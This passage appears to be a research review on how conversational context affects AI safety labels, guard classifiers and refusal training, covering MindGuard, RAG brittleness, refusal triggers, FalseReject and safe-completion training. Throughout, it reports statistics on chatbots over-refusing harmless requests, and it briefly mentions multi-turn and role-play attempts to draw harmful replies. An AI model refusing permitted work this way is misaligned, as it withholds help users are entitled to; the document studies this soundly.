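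### Guards that read the conversation

In therapy, a sentence like "I can't do this anymore" may refer to a job or to suicide, and the earlier conversation often shows which. In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) trained guards for mental-health chatbots on 5,812 user messages from simulated therapy conversations. A language model labeled each message using all of the user's other messages as context. Each trained guard reads the conversation up to the current message and marks that message as safe, a risk of self-harm or a risk to others.

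For the test set, ten psychologists played patients in conversations with a chatbot. Three other psychologists labeled 1,134 of the patients' messages, reading the preceding conversation but not the chatbot's next reply. The larger MindGuard model reached an AUROC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.982. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.970, and gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, about fifteen times MindGuard's size, scored 0.960. When each guard was set to catch 90% of the unsafe messages, MindGuard wrongly flagged 3.1% of the safe ones, Llama Guard 3 flagged 6.6%, and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 8.4%.

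Only 42 of the messages were unsafe, so the 0.012 gap between MindGuard and Llama Guard could be chance. At their default settings, MindGuard missed 5 unsafe messages and raised 32 false alarms, while Llama Guard missed 21 and raised 11, so a crisis service would probably prefer MindGuard's errors.

The researchers gave all of these guards the conversation and didn't run any of them without it. MindGuard was also trained on therapy conversations and on the psychologists' definitions of risk, either of which could explain its lead. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between MindGuard and Qwen3Guard, the model it was fine-tuned from. Fine-tuning cut false alarms from 15.0% to 3.1% at the same 90% recall, but some of that improvement must come from matching the test's definitions, because Qwen3Guard was applying its own general categories of harm.

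Farinhas and colleagues also attached the guards to simulated therapists and had simulated patients disclose a crisis partway through the conversation. Every guard again had the conversation history. One of the therapists missed 25.1% of the crises without a guard, about 14% with the best general guard, and 7.6% with the smaller MindGuard.

### When length gives the answer away

A guard classifier can seem to use conversational context when it has only learned how long unsafe conversations tend to be. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik found an extreme case in a public collection based on CoSafe, a dataset of conversations in which a harmful request emerges over several turns. All 750 of these conversations have three user messages and all 1,050 comparison conversations have one, so counting user messages separates the two groups perfectly (an AUROC of 1). The comparison group also includes many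 direct requests for harmful material, so it is not a set of harmless conversations.

The paper's simplest detector, a weighted sum of three signals, scored 0.9999 on this collection. Its score fell to 0.083 when the comparison group was replaced with 132 ordinary chats that also had three user messages. This is far worse than guessing, because the detector ranked ordinary chats as riskier than harmful ones. Ordinary chats change topic, and the detector treated topic changes as a sign of danger.

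The main comparison on human-written dialogues, published in July 2026, used the same 750 conversations and 222 ordinary chats, again with three user messages each. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695, CRA-Net 0.919, a variant of CRA-Net 0.929, and Qwen3Guard 0.997. CRA-Net had trained only on artificial conversations, so some of what it learned carried over to human-written text. But Llama Guard 3 had scored 0.996 on the artificial conversations, and a developer who tested it only on those would have been far too confident in it.

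Matching the lengths removes only one shortcut. The harmful and ordinary conversations come from different collections, and the researchers had filtered the ordinary ones to exclude unsafe keywords. A guard could therefore score well by detecting alarming words, without connecting one turn to another. The comparison doesn't test the guards on the last message alone, which would have helped to rule this out.

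Qwen3Guard's reported error rate also raises doubts. To catch 90% of the harmful conversations, it supposedly has to flag every ordinary one. A detector with that rate could have an AUROC of at most 0.95, so that rate and the 0.997 AUROC can't both be right for the same set of scores. CRA-Net ranked the conversations well, but anyone deploying it would have to choose a new threshold on real data. At the threshold chosen on artificial conversations, it flagged 1.8% of the ordinary chats and caught 20.7% of the harmful ones.

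### Does it matter how the turns fit together?

Hu and colleagues provide cleaner evidence because they changed only one part of a detector. They trained it on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others, each with a single label for the whole conversation. The full detector caught 92% of the unsafe conversations and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the safe ones. When they removed the network that compares the messages and simply averaged the message summaries instead, the detector caught 76% and wrongly flagged 4.6%.

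Both versions received the same messages, so the difference comes from how they combined them. An average ignores the order of the turns and dilutes one alarming message among many bland ones. The full detector can follow a change over several turns, but it can also just pick out the worst message, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two abilities. Testing a version that scored each message alone and kept the highest score would have helped separate them.

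The detector also beat much larger models. Its F1 was 0.9394, against a reported 0.8691 for Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose Anthropic model since superseded. (The precision and recall reported for Opus, 90.6% and 78.3%, give an F1 of 0.84.) The comparison favors the detector because it was trained on this task with conversations from some of the same collections as the test, although Hu and colleagues removed duplicates. The result shows that a small guard trained for the task can outperform a large model that wasn't, but it doesn't show that the large model lacked context.

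Another of Hu and colleagues' baselines tests the value of a longer history more directly, though they don't present it that way. Llama 3.3 70B, a general model from Meta, caught 36.2% of the unsafe conversations when it read only the last four turns. It caught 37.0% when it read the full conversation three times, looking for a different kind of evidence each time, and took a majority vote. The false-alarm rates were 3.4% and 3.2%, respectively. The comparison is imperfect because the instructions differed as well as the length, but the detection rate rose by less than one percentage point with the full history.

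### How much of the history can a guard do without?

If most of the useful evidence is in what the user wrote, a guard could skip the chatbot's long replies. Kim tested this by training three guards on 779 conversations, either in full or with the user's messages alone. The shortened versions formatted the messages as a bulleted list, a numbered list or lines of Python code. The table shows recall on 2,037 conversations from SafeDialBench, a benchmark of attempts to draw harmful replies from a chatbot over several turns.

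| Guard | Full conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

Shortening the conversation lowered recall in eight of the nine cases. The exception was Qwen3Guard, whose recall rose from 54.9% to 93.8% with 94.6% fewer tokens when the messages were listed with hyphens. When the same messages were numbered instead, its recall was only 33.6%, so the 60-point gap must come from the formatting or from the training runs. Strangely, Qwen3Guard also scored exactly 54.9% on full conversations in all three training runs, although the other guards' scores varied.

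The 93.8% recall can't be judged without a false alarm rate, because a guard that flags everything has a recall of 100%. Kim reports false alarms only for Llama Guard, on a smaller test with 93 harmless conversations. On that test, Llama Guard caught 98% of the harmful conversations in every format and wrongly flagged 1% or 2% of the harmless ones. With the same method, it missed about three-quarters or more of SafeDialBench, so success on one collection doesn't reliably predict success on another.

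Kim also reports that compression cuts the tokens needed for training 93-fold, from 15.7 million to 169,000. The larger figure includes nearly 7.3 million tokens for generating the chatbot's replies, although some of the conversations came from Anthropic collections that already contain replies. It also assumes training on every partial version of each conversation, whereas the compressed method uses each conversation once. By Kim's formula, training on each full conversation once would take roughly 1.5 million tokens, so compression alone still gives about a ninefold reduction.

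Dropping the chatbot's replies can remove important context. If the chatbot asks "Do you mean your dog?" and the user answers "Yes, how much would it take?", the user's messages alone may never mention a dog. Kim acknowledges that dropping the replies also hides whether the chatbot has begun to comply with a harmful request. A compression method that kept short replies and questions might preserve some of this context while adding little text, but Kim did not test one.

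### Text that should not change the verdict

More text can also make a guard worse. Many products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and pastes the results into the prompt. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested whether such documents affect guards. They compared the verdicts of five guards on 6,795 harmful requests, with and without five related Wikipedia passages added to each request. The verdicts should have stayed the same, because an encyclopedia article doesn't make a harmful request acceptable.

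On average, 10.9% of the verdicts on requests changed, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. The share of verdicts that changed ranged from about 3% to 24% across classifiers, and Llama Guard 4 was the least stable. For replies, 8.4% of verdicts changed. The researchers checked 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64% were from right to wrong.

Length doesn't seem to be the main cause, because a single passage changed many verdicts and ten changed only slightly more. Relevance doesn't seem to be the main cause either, because randomly chosen passages also changed many verdicts. They changed fewer than related passages did for some guards, but for Llama Guard 4 they changed more verdicts on requests.

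The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,569 harmless requests that guards often mistake for harmful ones. About 14% of the verdicts changed, but this time two-thirds of the changes were corrections. Together, the results suggest that calm, factual text pushes guards toward "safe" whatever the request, which prevents some false alarms but also makes guards miss some harmful requests. A long, friendly conversation might have the same effect, although She and colleagues tested only documents.

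Simple remedies helped little. Letting gpt-oss-120B reason for longer reduced the share of verdicts that changed by about half a percentage point for requests and 1.5 points for replies. Telling the guards to ignore the documents made verdicts more stable in several cases, but for four of the five guards, a larger share of the changed verdicts on requests went from right to wrong.

A guard needs to ignore a passage about veterinary medicine from a search engine but take account of a user who says their dog is dying, even though both are extra text about animals. If verdicts change when a developer adds the history, that doesn't show that the guard has interpreted it correctly, so the developer has to check whether the new verdicts are right.

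### Why added context may make no difference

If a guard scores the same with and without the context, that doesn't show the context is useless, because the test, the labels or the guard itself can also cause this result.

The test may contain too few items that depend on context. If context decides the right answer for 5% of the items, a guard that gets them all right will have an overall accuracy only 2.5 percentage points higher than one that guesses on them. Ordinary variation between training runs can hide a gain that small. This is a likely reason the 2020 experiment with Wikipedia comments found no benefit from adding the previous comment.

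The training labels may also have been assigned without context, which teaches a guard to ignore the conversation history. If the test labels were assigned the same way, a guard that uses the history correctly will lose points for it.

Finally, a guard may be unable to use the context it receives. In the comparison by Mishra and colleagues, adding the reply raised off-the-shelf DeBERTa-v3's score only from 0.071 to 0.076. After the model was fine-tuned on complete exchanges, adding the reply raised its score from 0.444 to 0.683 on the same test pairs. The labels depended on the reply by definition, so neither a shortage of relevant items nor context-free test labels can explain the small gain before fine-tuning. DeBERTa had learned to detect injections in requests and needed further training to use replies. Llama 3.3's tiny gain from reading full conversations may have a similar cause, though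 that test may also have contained too few conversations that were still unclear after four turns.

To separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the input, researchers need to train guards on labels made with the conversation history and on labels made without it, in each case both with and without the history as input. Pavlopoulos and colleagues did this in 2020, but with very few toxic comments. The newer studies have far more data, but none trains the same guard on both kinds of label. A developer whose guard seems to perform no differently with the history can start by asking annotators how many of the test items need it, which costs much less than relabeling the training data.

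## How does refusal training inherit the error?

Refusal training turns each safety label into a reply for the chatbot to imitate. If an annotator who can't see the conversation marks a harmless message unsafe, training teaches the chatbot to refuse it. Several experiments show refusals spreading from harmful requests to harmless ones with similar wording. Those experiments started from requests that really were harmful, so they show how a wrong label would spread, but not how many of today's refusals come from missing context.

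### From a label to a habit

In the simplest kind of refusal training, developers pair each request labeled harmful with a refusal and each harmless request with a useful answer, then fine-tune the model to produce those replies. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training reduces as

loss = α × (loss on refusals of harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answers to harmless requests)

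The loss on a reply is small when the model gives that reply a high probability, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to safety. The formula doesn't mark which part of a request justified the refusal. In an example from Xue and colleagues, a user wants help creating a video in which actors pose as genuine customers. The deceit is the harmful part, but the refusal follows "can you help me" and "create a video" just as reliably. They call these harmless cues *refusal triggers*.

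A context-free label can make this worse in two ways. If annotators picture a quarrel when they read "How much would put him to sleep for good?", the dog owner's message enters the training data with a refusal attached. The data then lack an example in which the same words follow a talk with the vet and get a helpful answer, which could have taught the model the difference. If annotators picture the dog instead, the model is trained to answer those words and may also answer them after a quarrel.

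In use, the chatbot receives the earlier turns, unlike a guard that reads one message, and it has learned from its general training what vets do. But refusal training does little to teach it to apply that knowledge if the replies in the training data never depend on the earlier turns.

### Testing refusal triggers

To test the idea, Xue and colleagues asked GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from each harmful training request and keep everything else. They checked that GPT-4o would answer the cleaned version and tried again if it wouldn't. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. They also made three rewordings, each further from the original.

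They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that had lost its original safety training. The table shows how often it refused the harmless requests.

| Harmless request | Before training | Trained on refusals and answers (α = 0.2) | Trained on refusals only (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned version | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Close paraphrase | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
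| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

The last column is weak evidence, since a model trained only on refusals will refuse almost anything. The α = 0.2 column is more useful. There, the model refused less often as the wording moved away from the harmful originals, which fits the explanation, although a 45% refusal rate is still high for requests as vague as how to obtain documents safely from an office.

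A second experiment changed the harmless half of the training data. One copy of the model learned from about 22,000 general instructions in Alpaca, a public dataset, and another from 248 harmless examples built from the cleaned requests. The Alpaca copy refused 57.2% of ordinary requests in a test set called Koala, and the other copy refused 21.1%. When the researchers built the harmless examples from the more distant rewordings, refusals on Koala rose to 54.6% and 60.3%. So showing the model the same wording with an innocent purpose helps, and a few hundred close matches helped more than thousands of unrelated examples. However, the model also complied with 8.0% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, up from 1.4%.

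The Alpaca copy also refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems, which share little wording with requests about crimes. It seems to have learned to refuse in general, so comparing the matched copy with it makes the matched examples look better than a comparison with a well-trained model would. The matched copy still refused Koala requests four times as often as the model had before training. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by looking for phrases like "Sorry, I cannot", so a reply that apologized and then helped would count as a refusal.

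Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, give a mathematical reason for the spread. If a model trains on refusing request *x*, its probability of refusing another request *x*′ changes roughly in proportion to the similarity between the two:

ΔP(refuse | *x*′) ∝ K(*x*′, *x*)

K measures how much an adjustment made for one request also changes the model's output for another. Lu and colleagues estimated it for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that look harmful, and 25 ordinary ones. The harmful and harmful-looking prompts remained very similar by this measure throughout training, so teaching the model to refuse one group kept making it refuse the other too.

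They trained their models on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, refused over 90% of harmful prompts, but they also refused over 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful. Early in training, a smaller model had about a 10% probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms.

By this account, the two users who ask about "him" are the hardest possible case. Their last messages are identical, so only the conversation history can distinguish them, and a model can learn to respond to them differently only if its training data include both histories with different replies.

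The framing of a request can also become a trigger for refusal. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) looks at harmless requests wrapped in role-play, hypotheticals or persona instructions, which resemble attempts to get around safety training. A model with 8 billion parameters refused such requests 17.5% of the time, and refused 9% of the prompts all four times it was given them. If every attempt had the same independent chance of refusal, only about one prompt in a thousand would have been refused all four times, so something about particular prompts must trigger the refusals.

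### When an earlier turn makes the request acceptable

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie et al., 2025) introduces MS-XSB, a multi-turn test with 30 scenarios, such as a German lesson or a world of magic. Each scenario is followed by 20 prompts that are acceptable within it but often not outside it. In the German lesson, the user asks for a translation of a question about buying weapons on the dark web. The researchers tested four open models with and without the conversation history, and sorted the replies by hand into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal.

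With the history, DeepSeek-R1 complied fully with 70% of the first five prompts and 56% of all twenty, which implies a rate of about 51% on the last fifteen. Qwen2-VL, the weakest of the four, fell from just under 40% on the first five to 27% on all twenty. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models' replies drift away from what the scenario calls for, and that the drift builds up as each reply becomes context for the next.

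A simpler explanation for the decline is that the models receive the scenario's text only with the first prompt. After that, they receive only the new prompt and up to four of their own most recent replies, so by the sixth turn even the reply to the first prompt is gone. A model can then recognize the German lesson only if its recent replies show that it is one. The decline is therefore closer to what happens in a long chat when the software drops the early turns, and it doesn't show that models ignore context they have.

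Removing the history generally lowered full compliance, as expected if the models were using it. Without it, three models fully refused about as often or slightly less often, so much of their lost compliance became partial refusals. Only DeepSeek-Coder refused far more often. Many of these prompts are unsafe outside their scenario, so a refusal without the history may be correct. The comparison therefore measures how much a model uses context, and only the results with the history are evidence about over-refusal.

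Longer exchanges don't always produce more refusals. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how often eight models refused harmful tasks in single-turn and multi-turn tests. The rates differed by 6.3 percentage points on average, with four models refusing more in the multi-turn test and four refusing less. The tests also differed in other ways, so this is only a rough check.

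### Training on requests that look harmful

If triggers cause over-refusal, adding harmless requests that contain them to the training data should reduce it. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides about 16,000 such requests. One language model wrote them and another judged whether they were unsafe. A request stayed in the dataset only if at least one chatbot refused it and a final check found it harmless. Each training reply points out that the request has a safe and an unsafe reading, answers the safe one in detail, and adds a warning about the other.

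Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 from FalseReject. They counted full compliance or safe partial help as a success for harmless requests, and refusal or safe partial help as a success for harmful ones.

| Model and test | General data only | With FalseReject |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, harmless requests from FalseReject | 57.4% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, harmless requests from OR-Bench | 44.6% | 64.7% |
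| Llama 3 8B, harmful requests from SORRY-Bench | 94.7% | 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harmless requests from FalseReject | 65.5% | 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harmless requests from OR-Bench | 53.3% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harmful requests from SORRY-Bench | 91.8% | 94.7% |

Scores on FalseReject's own test are near-perfect partly because the same process generated the training and test requests. OR-Bench, a separate collection of harmless requests that chatbots tend to refuse, is a fairer test, and the gains on it were 20 and 24 points. The scoring also favors models trained this way, because it counts a reply that hedges between two readings as a success whether the request is harmless or harmful.

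All of these requests stand alone, so FalseReject teaches a model to cope with missing context but gives it no practice in using the context it has. Such a model might explain veterinary euthanasia to the dog's owner and then warn against harming people. That answer would be much better than a refusal, but odd after several turns of conversation about the dog.

### Can the user talk the model round?

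*Useless but Safe?*, published in April 2026, tests whether chatbots become more helpful once a user explains a harmless purpose. It starts from 398 alarming requests and simulates 5,970 conversations. In some, the user follows up by giving the purpose, while in others the user complains, rephrases the request or just says "I see, okay." Each request has a checklist of the harmless information the user wants, with 18 items on average. The score is the share of those items that the model covers.

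The table shows scores for three of the 14 models. The last column gives the share of conversations with a harmful reply, first after one turn and then by the end of conversations in which the user explained.

| Model | Request alone | Purpose given at once | Longer chat, no purpose given | Longer chat, purpose given | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 28.5% | 49.9% | 7.9% → 12.2% |
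| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 42.8% | 65.4% | 4.3% → 22.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 70.7% | 49.6% | 75.2% | 9.4% → 65.0% |

Thirteen of the 14 models covered more of the checklist in a longer chat with an explanation than in a single reply to a user who stated the purpose upfront. Longer chats have an advantage in this comparison because an item counts if any of several replies covers it. A better comparison is between longer chats with and without an explanation, where the explanation raised coverage by about 21 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 23 for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Qwen3-Next-80B.

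The kind of follow-up mattered too. Replies covered 16.4 points more of the checklist than the model's average reply after a user justified the request, and 7.1 points less after a user complained about the model's caution.

If a chatbot had learned to react only to alarming words, a user's explanation would help little, because those words would still be in the conversation. These results therefore rule out the strongest worry, that refusal training makes chatbots unable to use context at all. The models can use context, but at first they give harmless users much less help than those users need.

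As conversations went on, harmful replies barely increased for Claude Haiku 4.5, while nearly two-thirds of Qwen3-Next-80B's conversations eventually contained one. Longer conversations also offer more chances for a harmful reply. Every simulated user was honest, so the benchmark can't show which models would believe the man with the grudge if he falsely claimed to own a dog.

There is much less evidence on the opposite error, in which a model answers a harmless-looking request whose danger lies in an earlier turn. Safety fine-tuning has failed to transfer to DailySafe, the set of everyday tasks with photographs, but that test also measures the model's behavior and doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

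### Judging the reply instead of the request

A developer can also base refusal training on whether the reply would do harm rather than whether the request deserves a refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. The paper criticizes the older method because small changes in wording could decide the outcome. For example, OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information.

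Safe-completion training has two stages. The model first imitates examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a limited answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. It then generates its own replies and receives a reward for each:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A seriously unsafe reply has a safety score of 0, so it gets no reward however helpful it is. A flat refusal is safe but scores low on helpfulness. A reply can also score well by helping indirectly, for example by explaining a risk or suggesting a lawful alternative.

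Suppose the dog's owner asks about "him". With invented scores, a reply stating a lethal dose might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might get 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A reply that explains that the vet works out the dose and describes what the owner will see might get 0.8 and 1, for a reward of 0.8. That last reply would also do little harm if the user were the man with the grudge. The developer needs to know less about the user when a useful reply is safe in either case.

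But a judge that scores replies still needs the conversation history. Without it, the judge could give the wrong safety score to "It won't hurt him, and you are doing the kind thing." OpenAI's policy also requires a refusal when a user clearly states a harmful intent, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. OpenAI's published grading instructions include the conversation along with the final reply, so graders at least have a chance to notice such a statement.

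To test the method, the researchers trained two models with the same architecture, general training data and amount of safety training. One learned to refuse and the other learned safe completion. The researchers tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four replies to each prompt, and used another model to grade the replies.

The safe-completion model was safer on *dual-use* requests, which could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on the rest. Its safe replies were slightly more helpful for harmless and dual-use requests. For malicious requests, they scored more than one point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale. Part of that last gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a flat refusal the lowest score even when refusing is correct.

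The same team also asked people who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy to compare o3's and GPT-5 Thinking's replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. GPT-5 Thinking had been trained with safe completion.

| Human judgment | Refusal training | Safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

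GPT-5 Thinking's safety gains over o3 were larger on the automatic grader's scores, at 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. On a separate set of 620 prompts about biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. Since these two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, only the matched pair can isolate the effect of the training method.

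Even the matched pair doesn't isolate the effect of missing context, because both the reward and the allowed kinds of reply changed, and the team broke the results down by intent and type of harm, not by whether the prompt had earlier turns. The experiment shows that replacing a yes-or-no decision with a judgment of the reply can make a model more helpful without making it less safe, but not how much of the old problem came from labels assigned without the conversation.

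Researchers have since continued in this direction without giving up refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method keeps the boundary between answering and refusing but makes the refusals more constructive.

### Other reasons models refuse too much

Correct labels can still produce over-refusal, as the work on similarity shows, and the wording of the refusals also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, and changed only the replies to the harmful requests. In one version, each reply began with a stock refusal like "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then explained why. In another, each reply contained only the explanation.

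Llama 3.1 8B complied with 39% of the harmless prompts in XSTest after training on the first version, and with 71% after training on explanations alone. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. Explanations that named the specific harm worked better than vague ones (80% against 66%). Every version used the same requests and labels, so missing context can't explain these differences.

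*RISA* (2026) notes that earlier work on Llama models found that a little safety data improved safety, while too much made the models refuse safe prompts. The instructions given to a finished model can have a similar effect. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) reports that long safety rules tended to make models match harmless requests to forbidden categories that didn't apply.

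Faults in *preference data*, the comparisons in which raters pick the better of two replies, are more likely to push the other way. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check the "chosen" and "rejected" replies in two popular datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the single-turn part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. GPT-4o-mini classified the chosen reply as unsafe in 82.2% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and the rejected reply as safe in 87.2% of the HH-RLHF pairs.

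Kumar and colleagues describe the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF as effectively inverted. They also report how many pairs they kept because the chosen reply was safe and the rejected one unsafe. From that count, we can work out the rest and check whether most of the labels were backwards, as these figures seem to suggest.

| Chosen reply | Rejected reply | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
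| Safe | Unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Truly inverted pairs are rare. In most PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, both replies are unsafe, and "chosen" means only that the reply is the less harmful one. In most HH-RLHF pairs, both replies are safe, and people chose the more helpful one. A developer who treats every chosen reply as safe would teach a model to comply with harmful requests. That could explain missed refusals, but it doesn't explain over-refusal well.

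### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have trained two chatbots on the same messages, one with context-free labels and one with in-context labels. Kim and Kim come closest, but they kept the labels fixed and changed the wording of the replies.

Researchers would sample later messages from real chats. One panel would label each message alone, and another would label it with its history. For each set of labels, the researchers would pair "unsafe" messages with refusals and "safe" messages with answers. They would then train two copies of a model with no earlier safety training, one on each set. Both copies would receive the full history as input, so the training sets would differ only in the labels and the resulting replies.

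The two sets should contain the same number of refusals, because extra refusals can make a model more cautious regardless of what the labels are based on. A third copy of the model, trained on labels from a second context-free panel, would show how much two models differ just because annotators disagree.

The researchers would test all three copies on pairs of conversations that end in the same message, like the ones about "him". If missing context causes the errors, the copies trained on context-free labels should refuse more dog owners, help more people with a grudge, or both. The effect might be hard to see in a random sample. If only one label in twenty changes, as in the studies of online comments, the two training sets would differ on about 500 of 10,000 messages, so the researchers would do better to look for messages whose meaning depends on what came before.

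## What do personas, system prompts and the user's circumstances change?

An annotator who has read every turn of a chat can still lack the information needed to label it correctly. The dataset may omit the system prompt with the operator's instructions, a threat may be made by a character in a story, or the user may have an illness that they never mentioned. Adding this context would correct many labels, but much of it is unverified claims, and people can exploit labels that rely on them.

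### The same reply in two products

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a common painkiller, and it correctly states the largest safe dose and explains what an overdose does to the liver. In a reference tool for hospital pharmacists, this is a routine answer. In a furniture shop's customer service chat, the question is so out of place that it suggests the user may be in trouble, and a good reply would mention a doctor or a poison helpline. The exchange is the same in both products, so a dataset that drops the system prompt can't label the two cases differently.

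Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a public description of how the company wants its Claude models to behave, discusses a request for medical information that could endanger a vulnerable person. It says Claude should be more willing to answer if the system prompt indicates that users work in skilled occupations that need specialized knowledge. If the product has nothing to do with medicine, such as a coding assistant, Claude should probably hesitate and suggest better resources. A general assistant should lean toward answering, perhaps with a note about safety and mental health. In these examples the system prompt is evidence about who is likely to be asking, as the vet's app was for the message about "him".

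A system prompt also sets rules, and breaking them isn't always unsafe. If a bank restricts its chatbot to questions about accounts and the chatbot writes a limerick, it has broken the bank's rule without harming anyone. If annotators mark the limerick "unsafe", a guard model trained on their labels may learn to block limericks. Dataset builders can avoid this by recording whether a reply does harm separately from whether it follows the operator's directions.

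### Who may change the rules

OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions in its Model Spec by who gave them. At the top are "root" rules, which come only from the Spec and which nobody can override. Below them are OpenAI's system-level rules, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. At the bottom are "guidelines", defaults that context can override without an explicit instruction. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. The same swear word would break that guideline in an ordinary chat but not in the pirate chat, while root rules apply in both.

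Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the spec line by line with the October 2026 version and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. In Newsroom America's summary, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends this arrangement by arguing that the alternative would be to train models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society, which would mean OpenAI settling moral questions for everyone who uses its models.

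OpenAI did change the level of one rule, moving the duty to control the side effects of an agent's actions from root level to user level, where users can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. Even so, a label like "violates the Model Spec" needs a date, because an annotator using the 2025 version and one using the 2026 version could read the same transcript carefully and disagree.

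The new guidance on context also covers files and tool results. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a preference the model has merely inferred must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. The model should also weigh the usefulness of a remembered fact against the risk that it is out of date, misunderstood or unsuitable for the audience. In one example, a woman has told the model that she is pregnant. The model may consider this when answering her, but must not reveal it in a message it drafts to her colleagues. A sentence about her pregnancy could therefore be helpful in a private reply but breach her privacy in an email. An annotator has to know where the text is going to label it, and a bare transcript may not show that.

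Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. The pregnancy example may have this problem. A harder case would be a message to the woman's manager explaining why she can't travel, because leaving out the pregnancy might defeat its purpose.

These documents describe what the companies want, so they can help determine the correct label, but they are poor evidence of how models behave. KIberblick points to OpenAI's own statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The two companies also ask for different kinds of judgment. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as rules of action and Anthropic's as more concerned with character. An annotator can check fairly mechanically which of two instructions ranks higher, but needs more discretion to decide what a system prompt implies about a product's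 users.

### Classifiers that read the policy

Some guard classifiers take a written policy as part of their input. Llama Guard reads a list of harm categories along with the conversation, and the gpt-oss-safeguard models read a policy that the developer has written. Such a guard estimates

*f*(*m*, *c*, π)

where *m* is the target message, *c* its context and π the policy. The output means "unsafe under this policy", so the developer can change the policy without retraining the guard.

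Suppose a chatbot tells someone how to take an illegal drug at lower risk. The reply is unsafe under the policy of a children's homework service, but a charity that works with drug users may want exactly that reply, and withholding it could be more dangerous. A fixed classifier has to mislabel the reply for one of these services, whereas a policy-conditioned classifier can label it correctly for both if it applies each service's policy rather than the idea of harm it learned in training.

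This also affects how developers should read test scores. A guard that correctly applies the charity's policy loses points if the test's labels follow the homework service's policy. Such a mismatch may partly explain MindGuard's lead over general guards on therapy conversations.

A policy specifies which facts matter but doesn't supply them. A guard can't apply a rule that depends on the user's age without information about that age. If a developer pastes in a general policy but leaves out the system prompt, the guard may be unable to identify which product it is protecting.

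### When does fiction change the harm?

A fictional frame can remove some harms and leave others unchanged. A villain's threat to the hero has no real target, so it doesn't frighten readers who know it's a story. But if a character recites correct instructions for making a poison, a reader can follow them just as well as if they came from a manual.

| Why the text would be harmful | What a fictional frame changes | Example |
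|---|---|---|
| It threatens or insults a real person | Usually removes the harm, if the target is invented | A villain threatens the hero |
| It contains dangerous information that works | Only the wording | A character recites correct instructions |
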